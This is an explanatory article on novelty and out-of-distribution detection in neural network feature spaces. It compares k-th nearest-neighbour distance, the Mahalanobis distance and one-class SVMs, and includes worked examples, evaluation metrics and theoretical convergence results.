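# Nearest-neighbour distance and one-class SVMs for novelty detection in deep feature spaces

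## Novelty detection on a network's features

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a system's training data. Machine-learning papers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) and the rest in-distribution, or normal. The task matters most for classifiers, the neural networks that sort images, texts or sounds into a fixed list of classes, because they normally have no class for "none of these". A common approach leaves the network unchanged and measures how far its internal representation of an input lies from its representations of the training data. Two methods of doing this are older than deep learning. One measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and the other, the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM), fits a boundary around those examples.

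### Why a classifier needs a separate test

Most classifiers assume that the classes in their training data are the only ones that exist, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed-set assumption. In use, however, a classifier can receive inputs that belong to none of those classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog-and-cat classifier shown a fox, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Because these classifiers can only choose among their training classes, they label the fox as a dog or a cat and the selfies as dishes.

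One might hope that the network would at least give such answers with low confidence. Its last layer produces one number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so no probability remains for anything else. They depend only on the differences between logits, which the exponential magnifies. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs, and the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by 5, softmax gives a 99.3% probability of a cat.

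In practice, classifiers can be highly confident about inputs unlike their training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general result for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. An input scaled up without limit eventually stays inside a single region, where the logits grow at different rates. The gap between the largest logit and the rest therefore keeps growing, and the confidence tends to 100% for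 almost every starting input. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but it rules out any general guarantee that confidence falls with distance from the training data.

### Feature vectors and the reference set

A classifier can be divided into two parts. The first turns an input x into a feature vector φ(x), also called an embedding, which is the output of the penultimate layer. The second turns that vector into logits. The vector has 512 entries in the ResNet-18 that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used on small images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and 1,024 in the larger SwinV2-B that Müller and Hein (2025) examined in *Mahalanobis++*. Passing the normal training data through the first part produces the reference set, the vectors against which a detector compares each new input.

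Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argued that novel inputs are easier to recognise in these feature vectors than in the softmax output, which they considered overfitted to the labels. With two classes, cat and dog, softmax confidence depends only on which side of the boundary a vector lies and how far from it. A vector far on the cat side therefore gets a high confidence even if no training cat has a vector near it. Its distance from the training cats' vectors can still be measured in the feature space.

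Distances between raw pixels fail because they depend more on colour and background than on content. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) shows a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to other cats. Distances between features can work because training a classifier tends to group images of the same class and separate the classes.

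### Setting a threshold from normal data

A detector gives each input a novelty score s(x), which is higher for more novel inputs, and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold λ. The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance from φ(x) to its k-th nearest vector in the reference set as the score, while the one-class SVM uses the input's position relative to its fitted boundary. Many papers, including the one by Sun and colleagues, reverse the sign so that a high score means normal, and inputs are flagged when they score below the threshold.

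Valdenegro-Toro advises against training a second classifier on examples of novelty unless the novel inputs are known in advance. Such a classifier tends to do well on the kind of novelty in its training data and to fail on other kinds, which are practically endless. The threshold therefore has to be set from normal data alone. Sun and colleagues choose it so that a high share of normal inputs, typically 95%, passes.

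Suppose that ten normal images, held back from the reference set, receive these invented scores:

0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.71

A threshold of 0.47 accepts nine of the ten. To accept at least 95% of ten images, the detector must accept all of them, so the threshold rises to 0.71. One odd but normal image has raised the threshold by half, though it would have little effect among thousands of held-back images. The images are held back because an image in the reference set would be at distance zero from its own vector, and so would look more familiar than any new image could.

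### FPR95 and AUROC

Testing the detector does require some novel inputs. If five of them score 0.36, 0.45, 0.62, 0.80 and 0.95, the first three fall below the threshold of 0.71 and pass as normal, so the detector wrongly accepts 60% of the novel inputs. This is the FPR95, the false positive rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, and a lower value is better. If the threshold had to accept only 90% of normal inputs, it would be 0.47 and the false positive rate would be 40%.

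"Positive" here means "accepted as normal", but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts novel inputs as the positives. Its FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones. In the example, catching all five novel images requires a threshold just below 0.36, which also flags four of the ten normal images. This gives an FPR@95 of 40%, whereas the first definition gave 60% on the same scores, so figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

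The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random normal one. The example's five novel and ten normal images form 50 such pairs. The novel image at 0.36 scores higher than six normal images, the one at 0.45 higher than eight, the one at 0.62 higher than nine, and the last two higher than all ten. The novel image therefore scores higher in 43 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 86%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that treating the normal class as positive instead, with the scores negated, leaves the AUROC unchanged.

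The AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a badly calibrated score can still do well on it. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, the digit classifier's confidence averaged 89% on several kinds of novel input, but it was usually higher on real digits, and it reached an AUROC of 91% as a novelty score. Softmax confidence is therefore a serious baseline for any feature-based method.

Neither measure reflects how rare novel inputs are. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs flags the other 5%, so if one input in a thousand is novel, the detector raises about fifty false alarms for every novel input it receives.

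### One normal class or many

In the one-class setting, all the training data is treated as a single normal class. A standard test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, treats one digit as normal and the other nine as novel. In the multi-class setting, the normal data covers several classes. Yang and colleagues describe the corresponding test, which trains on six digits and treats the other four as novel. The detector does not have to identify which of the six digits an image shows, but it can use their labels, and its features come from a network trained to distinguish them.

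The one-class SVM was designed to learn from unlabelled normal data, which it treats as a single group. Researchers nevertheless often test it on data with many classes, whose features can form separate clusters. When Lee and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of a network's features for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classes appeared as ten clearly separate clusters. The SVM's boundary has to enclose all ten, or a thousand for the ImageNet photographs, while leaving out the gaps between them. A poor result on such data may reflect this mismatch as much as a weakness in the method.

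Good results in the one-class setting are weak evidence that a method will work in the harder one. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that performance on the common one-class image benchmarks had reached about 99% with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and that research on these benchmarks had largely stopped.

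### Novelties and outliers

Novelty detection assumes that every training example is normal and that odd examples arrive only later. Outlier detection starts from a collection that already contains odd examples and tries to find them, for instance to remove mislabelled pictures from a dataset. It has no separate training and test stages, and "normal" means whatever most of the collection looks like. People use the two terms loosely, and Ruff and colleagues treat them as interchangeable because much the same methods serve both purposes.

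The assumption that a reference set is clean should still be checked before the set is used, because an anomalous vector in it makes later inputs of the same kind look normal. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that a clean set is easy to obtain in many applications but not in all. In physical measurements, for example, some noise is unavoidable.

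### Near and far novelty

Novel inputs also differ in how closely they resemble normal ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other small photographs of objects, such as those in CIFAR-100, as near novelty, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far novelty. ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied for them to separate near from far by content, so they counted datasets as near if existing detectors did poorly on them and far if the detectors did well.

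Near novelty can cause every feature-based score to fail. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without features that separate cats from dogs, and the vectors of the two animals overlapped heavily. A standard distance-based score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that far novelty is learnable under suitable conditions, and that the nearest-neighbour method is then consistent, meaning its error approaches the best achievable as the training data grows. Near novelty may not be learnable at all, and the conditions under which it is learnable remain an open question.

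Blurring photographs of dogs shifts their distribution without changing their class, and most benchmarks count only new classes as novel. Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which altered images of known classes must pass as normal, and found these tests markedly harder for every current approach. Distance in feature space alone does not show whether the class or only the image quality has changed.

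### The Mahalanobis distance

The usual rival to the two older methods is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to classifier features in 2018 and which assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, an ellipsoid of points that is densest at its centre, with the same shape for every class. The training data supplies a mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, pooled over the classes, which describes how widely the vectors spread around their means in each direction. With the sign set so that higher means more novel, the score is

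s(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

the squared distance to the closest class mean, with each direction measured relative to its own spread. If the clouds have a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a point two units from the mean scores 4/4 = 1 on the first axis and 4/0.25 = 16 on the second. The method has no settings to tune and keeps only the means and one matrix, but it depends on the Gaussian assumption, and Sun and colleagues found with a statistical test that the feature vectors of each class in their networks were not Gaussian. The damage varies from network to network. Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 58.2% for SwinV2-B and 31.3% for another ImageNet network on the same novel images, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier. They traced the gap to the lengths of its feature vectors, which varied far more than Gaussian clouds would allow, and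 reduced the error by L2 normalisation, which divides each vector by its length so that only its direction remains.

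## The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The k-NN distance is the distance from an input's feature vector to the k-th nearest feature vector in the training data. It is short when the input resembles the training data, because k training vectors then lie close by, and longer when it doesn't.

Statisticians have used the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour to estimate the density of data since at least the early 1970s. Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim used it in 2000 to find outliers in large datasets, and Angiulli and Pizzuti used the mean distance to all k neighbours in 2002, according to *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019). Sun and colleagues applied the k-th distance to the features of deep classifiers in 2022. It performed poorly when they simply computed it on an ordinary classifier's features, and they report that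 L2 normalisation was critical.

### The algorithm step by step

1. Pass every training image through the network and keep its feature vector φ(x).
2. Divide each vector by its length, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1.
3. Store the n normalised vectors z₁, …, z_n as the reference set.
4. For a new input, compute its normalised vector z* in the same way, measure the distance ‖z_i − z*‖ to every stored vector, and sort the distances from smallest to largest. The k-th in this order is r_k(z*).
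5. Flag the input as novel if r_k(z*) exceeds the threshold λ, which comes from normal data alone.

For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues stored 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each and used k = 50. For ImageNet, where the vectors had 2,048 numbers, they used k = 1,000. The detector has no training of its own, and it uses the class labels only indirectly, through the network trained on them.

On the unit sphere, the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle θ between them, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. Some papers therefore use the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, which is half the squared Euclidean distance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) defines the score as the cosine distance to the k-th neighbour, and this ranks inputs exactly as r_k does.

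### The k-th distance and the mean distance

Suppose a network produces only two features. After normalisation, every vector lies on the unit circle, so an angle is enough to describe it. The raw vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), the point at about 53°. The raw vector (6, 8) maps to the same point. Two points separated by an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart.

Let the reference set hold a cluster of four vectors at 0°, 10°, 20° and 30°, and one stray vector at 100°. With k = 2, three new inputs receive these scores:

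| New input | Nearest distance | Second-nearest distance, r₂ | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°, inside the cluster | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| −40°, away from all five | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 95°, beside the stray | 0.09 | 1.07 | 0.58 |

The input at 95° has one very close neighbour and no others nearby. It is the most novel of the three inputs when scored by r₂, which does not depend on how close the first neighbour is. When scored by the mean distance, it is less novel than the input at −40°, because the short distance offsets the long one. The r₂ score is better if the close neighbour is a mislabelled image, while the mean is better if that neighbour is a rare but legitimate kind of training image.

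Gu and colleagues treat both scores as members of one family. If d₁, …, d_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the family is

( (d₁^q + … + d_k^q) / k )^(1/q).

Setting q = 1 gives the mean. As q grows, the largest distance dominates and the formula approaches r_k.

Neither the k-th distance nor the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours is consistently better. Sun and colleagues compared them on ImageNet, choosing the best k for each, and found that they performed about equally well. They preferred the k-th distance because it is easier to connect to theory. Gu and colleagues tested both as outlier detectors, with the anomalies already mixed into the data. On 23 real datasets the difference was not statistically significant, and on six others, most of them high-dimensional, the mean had a slightly higher AUROC every time. The gap could be large on individual datasets, however.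 On one collection of handwritten digits, the k-th distance reached an AUROC of 84% and the mean only 54%, probably because the anomalies there resembled each other. Each had a few close neighbours among the other anomalies, which lowered its mean distance.

Papers do not always distinguish the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour from the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes the method of Sun and colleagues as the mean, so a result labelled "kNN" may come from either score. The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance matters slightly more for the mean, because averaging cosine distances is equivalent to averaging squared Euclidean distances, which gives the longest distances more weight and can change the ranking.

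### From distance to density

A probability density describes how much of the data falls into a small region, relative to the region's size. To estimate it at a point z, draw a ball around z that just reaches the k-th neighbour. The ball contains k of the n reference vectors, a share of k/n. Its size follows from its radius r_k. Normalised vectors with m entries lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of a globe has two. A small patch of radius r on this surface has a size of about c·r^(m−1), where the constant c depends only on m. Dividing the share by the size gives the estimate

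p̂(z) = k / (c · n · r_k(z)^(m−1)).

Since k, n, c and m are the same for every input, the estimated density depends only on r_k and falls as r_k grows. In the circle example, m is 2 and a patch of radius r is an arc about 2r long, so c = 2. With n = 5 and k = 2, the estimated densities are 1.43 for the input at 12°, 0.24 at −40° and 0.19 at 95°. Data spread evenly round the circle would have a density of 0.16 everywhere.

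In 512 dimensions the exponent is 511, so a 1% increase in r_k divides the estimated density by about 160, and doubling r_k divides it by about 7 × 10^153.

### The link to an optimal classifier

Sun and colleagues use this estimate to justify the threshold rule. Suppose that a share ε of the inputs in use is novel, and that p_in and p_out are the densities of normal and novel feature vectors. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with vector z is normal is

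P(normal | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)].

The best possible classifier accepts the input when this probability reaches a level β, whose value depends on how costly each kind of error is. Nobody knows p_out in advance. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that novel vectors are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region of the normal data, so that p_out equals a constant c₀ where p_in is low and zero elsewhere. Where p_out equals c₀, the classifier accepts the input if

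p_in(z) ≥ βεc₀ / ((1 − β)(1 − ε)).

With β = ½ and one novel input in ten, for example, the normal density has to be at least a ninth of c₀. Replacing p_in with the estimate p̂ and solving for the distance turns this condition into a limit on r_k:

r_k(z) ≤ [ (1 − β)(1 − ε)k / (βε · c · n · c₀) ]^(1/(m−1)).

According to the theorem, the nearest-neighbour rule with this limit as its threshold makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier built from the estimated densities.

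The rule's agreement with the classifier is largely built into the proof, which places the edge of the novel region exactly where the rule starts rejecting inputs. The classifier also uses estimated densities, and its decisions are close to the true optimum only if novel data is spread evenly and the estimate is close to the true density.

### Novel data that does not spread evenly

If p_out varies from place to place, the optimal decision depends on the ratio of the normal and novel densities, but the nearest-neighbour distance reflects only the normal density. In an invented example, one input in ten is novel. The normal density is 0.2 at point A and 0.4 at point B, while the novel density is 0.01 at A and 4 at B. Because normal data is sparser at A, r_k is larger there and A gets the higher novelty score. Yet an input at A has a 99% probability of being normal, compared with only 47% at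 B.

Near novelty produces points like B. In Li and colleagues' test, for example, the vectors of the novel dogs lay among those of the training cats. Sun and colleagues present the even spread as a way to express ignorance about novel data, and they approximate it in their experiments with a varied collection of datasets. Two datasets spread in the same way would have produced the same error rate, but the rates differ widely. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the FPR95 was 18.5% on LSUN and 47.8% on Places365, both sets of scene photographs.

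### Convergence in 512 dimensions

To show that the estimated density approaches the true one, Sun and colleagues cite a convergence result from Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*. In the notation used here, it bounds the expected error by a constant times

(k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + 1/√k.

The first term comes from treating the density as uniform within the ball, and the second from the randomness of the sample. For the CIFAR-10 settings, k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, the first term is 0.001^(1/511), or about 0.99, and the second is 0.14. An estimate made without looking at the data would have a total error of at most 2, so a bound of 1.13 times an unknown constant is almost uninformative. Even a thousand times as many training images would lower the first term only to 0.97. For the ImageNet settings, the first term is above 0.99.

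Sun and colleagues also write that the error shrinks faster than this sum, but Zhao and Lai, their source, prove only that the error is at most proportional to it. The proof also requires that the normal density stay above some positive minimum wherever normal data occurs. If the density can fall towards zero, the estimate becomes poor in the sparse outer regions, where novel inputs tend to lie, because the ball has to grow so large there that it averages over places with very different densities.

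Using a different density estimator would not guarantee a faster rate. Zhao and Lai show that, under the same conditions, no density estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/(d+2)) for n samples in d dimensions. With 50,000 samples and 511 dimensions, n^(−1/(d+2)) is 0.98.

### Fewer dimensions than the vector has entries

Feature vectors with 512 entries may not vary freely in all 512 directions. If the vectors near a point lie close to a ten-dimensional curved surface, the share of data in a small ball grows with the tenth power of its radius, and the first term of the bound becomes 0.001^(1/10), or about 0.5. The bound is still loose, but it now improves noticeably with more data.

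The number of dimensions may differ from one part of the feature space to another, however. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, analyse this case for detectors that listen for faults in industrial machines, a task on which nearest-neighbour scores are among the best current methods. They write the distance as approximately

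r_k(x) ≈ ( k·U / (n · ρ(x) · V) )^(1/d(x)),

where ρ(x) is the local density, d(x) the local dimension, V the volume of a ball of radius 1 in that dimension, and U a random factor. With k/n = 0.001 and the product ρ(x)·V set to 1, the typical distance is 0.25 where the local dimension is 5 and 0.71 where it is 20. Normal inputs from a more varied part of the data can thus look more novel than the rest even if the density term is the same, and one threshold for all of them cannot correct this.

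If k stays fixed, the random factor U does not disappear as the reference set grows, but its effect is small at the settings above. With k = 50, the share of data inside the ball fluctuates by about 14%, which changes the distance by about 1.4% in ten dimensions.

### Ranking without an accurate density

A detector only has to give novel inputs larger distances than normal ones. It can do this without estimating the density, which is much harder to estimate than the distance. Let r be the radius at which a ball around a point contains a share k/n of the whole distribution, rather than of the sample. Gu and colleagues bound the gap between r_k and r, and the dimension does not appear as an exponent in their bound. For 50,000 points, 512 dimensions, k = 50 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.5·C for all possible points at once and about 0.004·C for the points in the sample. The constant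 C is larger where few data points lie near the edge of the ball. The smaller figure is more relevant because its proof compares a single point with a sample of other points, as the detector does with each new input.

The score provably separates normal from anomalous points if the two groups don't overlap, the normal data is densest away from its edges, and k exceeds the number of anomalies in the data. Every anomaly then scores higher than every normal point deep inside the normal region, and mistakes occur only near the region's edge. The guarantee covers far novelty but not anomalies that lie among the normal points, such as images of dogs whose features fall among those of cats.

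*Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) ranks points from a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians by their distance to the K-th neighbour, and the region that the detector accepts at a 5% false-alarm level matches the true density contour. No theorem guarantees this match for the features of a deep network, so the evidence for using the method there is empirical.

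### Comparison with the Mahalanobis distance

Sun and colleagues compared r_k with the Mahalanobis distance on the same networks. They trained some of these in the ordinary way and others with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together. The average FPR95 over the novel datasets was lower for r_k in every case:

| Normal data and training | k-NN distance | Mahalanobis distance |
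|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 29.15% | 37.94% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 11.07% | 16.52% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 54.68% | 87.43% |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 38.47% | 63.24% |

The results vary widely between datasets. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 than the k-th nearest neighbour distance on three of the five novel datasets: house numbers (9% against 28%), the iSUN scenes (6% against 25%) and textures (23% against 27%). Its average was worse because its FPR95 was much higher on LSUN (68% against 19%) and Places365 (84% against 48%).

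On ImageNet with ordinary training, the gap arises more because the Mahalanobis distance does badly than because r_k does well. The Mahalanobis distance accepted at least 97% of the novel images in three of the four datasets, slightly more than the 95% that random guessing would accept. The energy score, which uses only the logits, had an average FPR95 of 58.4%, not far above the 54.7% of r_k, and a better AUROC (86.2% against 84.4%). The average for r_k also depended heavily on textures, where r_k accepted only 11% of the novel images, compared with 78% on Places.

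As an explanation, Sun and colleagues point to the Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis distance. Their features failed the Henze–Zirkler normality test at the 5% level. But with CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class, the test can detect departures from normality that are too small to matter. The result shows that the assumption is false but not how much harm this does.

Müller and Hein measured the harm more directly in 2025, on 44 ImageNet networks and five novel datasets. In one vision transformer, the features behaved almost like Gaussian clouds, and the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 25.7%, against 54.3% for the k-NN distance. Averaged over all 44 networks, the FPR95 was 48.9% for the k-NN distance, 42.5% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the Mahalanobis distance on L2-normalised features. On a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, the kind of network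 on which r_k had done best in 2022, the same three figures were 47.0%, 95.5% and 44.5%. Normalisation alone corrected the Mahalanobis distance's failure on that network, so some of the advantage r_k showed on ordinary networks in 2022 may have come from its normalised features.

The evidence since 2022 is mixed. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that on penultimate-layer features the nearest-neighbour distance was more accurate than a Mahalanobis-based detector for both near and far novelty. However, Müller and Hein's comparison is broad, so it is still hard to argue that avoiding the Gaussian assumption is an advantage in general.

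### Road scenes, sounds and radar images

The method needs only feature vectors, so it also applies to other kinds of data. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) used it in *Far Away in the Deep Space* to find unfamiliar objects in road images, such as an animal in front of the car. Their networks assign a class to every pixel and produce a feature vector for each location in the image. The detector compares each vector with 100,000 reference vectors and takes the mean distance to the three nearest, which gives a map of novelty scores across the image.

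The result depended strongly on the network. Galesso and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when the locations with the highest scores really are novel. On a set of unusual road photographs, features from a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gave 27.8%, slightly below the 28.6% of a score computed from the same network's logits. Features from a small vision transformer gave 79.5%, against 56.4% for its logits. Transformers process features in several groups, called heads. Galesso and colleagues identify this design as one reason for the difference and connect it to the difficulty of nearest-neighbour search in high-dimensional spaces. Convolutional networks also improved when given a similar structure.

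Bukhsh and Saeed (2022) applied the algorithm of Sun and colleagues unchanged to audio in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. On a classifier of human sounds such as coughs and sneezes, r_k had an average FPR95 of 43.9%, against 61.8% for the best rival, a score based on gradients. On a classifier of spoken English keywords the margin was smaller, 17.0% against 20.0% for ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence. ODIN was slightly better on five of the seven novel datasets. r_k had the better average because of its results on the two that most resembled the training data, Spanish keywords and spoken commands, although it still accepted 39% and 52% of those recordings. Bukhsh and Saeed also note that a person can listen to the k nearest training recordings to hear what the detector compared an input with.

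A classifier can be right about inputs with a large r_k. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise vehicles in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise, and set the threshold so that r₁ would flag about 1% of such images. When they removed the noise, r₁ flagged between 48% and 92% of the images, depending on the network, but the networks still classified them accurately. r₁ flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images of the same vehicles, although the networks made more mistakes on them.

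## The one-class support vector machine

The one-class support vector machine fits a boundary around the training data and keeps only the vectors that determine that boundary, whereas the k-NN detector has to store every training vector.

An ordinary support vector machine separates two labelled classes with the widest possible gap. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) adapted it to unlabelled data in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) gave a longer account in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. Later papers usually cite the journal version by Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), which has the same title.

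### A region instead of a density

Platt and colleagues set out to find a simple region that a new normal point falls outside with probability at most ν, a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks in advance. The region also has to be small, because any sufficiently large region would satisfy this condition but would include novel inputs too.

A density estimate would also yield such a region, consisting of every point where the density exceeds some level. But it would yield a region for every ν, and a detector needs only one. In their review, Ruff and colleagues connect this argument to the principle of Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine, that when data is limited, one should avoid solving a general problem as a step towards a narrower one. The principle is attractive for 512-dimensional features, where the convergence bounds for density estimates are almost uninformative,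 but a good region may still be hard to find in so many dimensions.

### The kernel trick

A support vector machine can only draw flat boundaries (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more), which cannot enclose a cluster. Mapping the data into a space with more dimensions solves this, because a flat boundary there can correspond to a closed curve in the original space.

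Suppose that each input has two features, a and b, and that the mapping is

Φ(a, b) = (a², √2·ab, b²).

In the new space, the points whose first and third coordinates add up to 4 form a plane. In the original space, these are the points with a² + b² = 4, which form a circle of radius 2.

With 512 features, the same construction produces 131,328 coordinates, one for every square and every product of two features. But the algorithm needs only the inner products of the mapped points, the sums of the products of matching coordinates, and these can be computed without mapping the points. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) map to (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), whose inner product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The inner product of the original points is 3 + 2 = 5, and 5² is also 25. The function k(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩² equals the inner product of the mapped points for every pair x and y. A function that equals the inner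 product under some mapping is a kernel, and the kernel trick is to use kernel values wherever an algorithm needs inner products.

The usual kernel for novelty detection is the RBF, or Gaussian, kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

The kernel equals 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so it can measure similarity. The larger γ is, the faster the similarity falls with distance. The kernel corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions, so the kernel trick is necessary.

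### The optimisation problem

Let x₁, …, x_n be the feature vectors in the reference set, and let Φ be the kernel's mapping, which comes on top of the network's own φ. The one-class SVM separates the mapped vectors from the origin, the point whose coordinates are all zero, with a hyperplane as far from the origin as possible. It solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ_i ξ_i

subject to ⟨w, Φ(x_i)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i.

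The hyperplane consists of the points whose inner product with w equals the offset ρ. It is perpendicular to w and lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. The slack ξ_i measures how far training vector i falls short of the hyperplane, and it is zero for vectors on the side away from the origin.

The case without slack shows why this maximises the distance. Multiplying both w and ρ by a number t leaves the hyperplane where it is but changes the objective to ½t²‖w‖² − tρ. This is lowest at t = ρ/‖w‖², where it equals −½(ρ/‖w‖)². Since ρ/‖w‖ is the hyperplane's distance from the origin, minimising the objective maximises that distance. The slack terms let some vectors stay on the origin's side, but each unit of slack adds 1/(νn) to the objective, so a small ν penalises such exceptions heavily.

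With an RBF kernel, w has infinitely many coordinates, so no computer can solve the problem in this form. Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints, turn it into an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one weight α_i for each training vector. Setting the derivatives to zero gives three conditions. The derivative for w gives w = Σ_i α_i Φ(x_i), the one for ρ requires the weights to sum to 1, and those for the slacks put a ceiling of 1/(νn) on every weight. Substituting these conditions leaves

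minimise ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j)

subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ_i α_i = 1.

The dual problem depends on the training data only through kernel values. The double sum is the squared length of w, so the solution is the weighted average of the mapped vectors that lies closest to the origin. Dissimilar vectors have a shorter average than similar ones, so the weight tends to go to training vectors that are unlike the rest. Platt and colleagues solve the problem by adjusting two weights at a time, because the sum of the weights is fixed and no weight can change alone.

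### Support vectors and the score

The fitted function is

f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x) − ρ,

which is positive inside the boundary and negative outside. With the sign reversed so that higher means more novel, the novelty score is s(x) = ρ − Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x). The sum is a weighted average of the new input's similarities to the training vectors, and the input is novel if this average falls below ρ.

The support vectors are the training vectors with non-zero weight. A vector strictly inside the boundary has zero weight, and deleting it would not change the solution. A vector outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(νn). A vector on the boundary can have any weight from zero to this maximum. If its weight is strictly between the two, its weighted similarity equals ρ.

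Take the five reference vectors from the earlier circle example, at 0°, 10°, 20°, 30° and 100°, with γ = 1 and ν = 0.5. No weight can exceed 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4. The solution has ρ = 0.613 and these weights:

| Training vector | Weight α_i | Weighted similarity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.4 | 0.591 | outside |
| 10° | 0 | 0.619 | inside |
| 20° | 0 | 0.625 | inside |
| 30° | 0.2 | 0.613 | on the boundary |
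| 100° | 0.4 | 0.492 | outside |

The new input at 12° gets a score of −0.01 and is classified as normal. The input at −40° gets 0.30 and the one at 95° gets 0.11. The second-nearest distance r₂ ranked these two in the opposite order. The one-class SVM rejects the stray vector at 100° but also gives it the maximum weight, which lowers the novelty scores of nearby inputs.

A single stray vector has little influence in a realistic reference set. With 50,000 vectors and ν = 0.05, its weight is at most 0.0004. But a group of several hundred mislabelled images could make later images of the same kind look more familiar.

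### The ν-property

The parameter ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training vectors outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. This ν-property follows from the dual's constraints. Every vector outside the boundary has a weight of exactly 1/(νn), and the weights sum to 1, so at most νn vectors can be outside. Since no weight exceeds 1/(νn), at least νn support vectors are needed for the weights to sum to 1.

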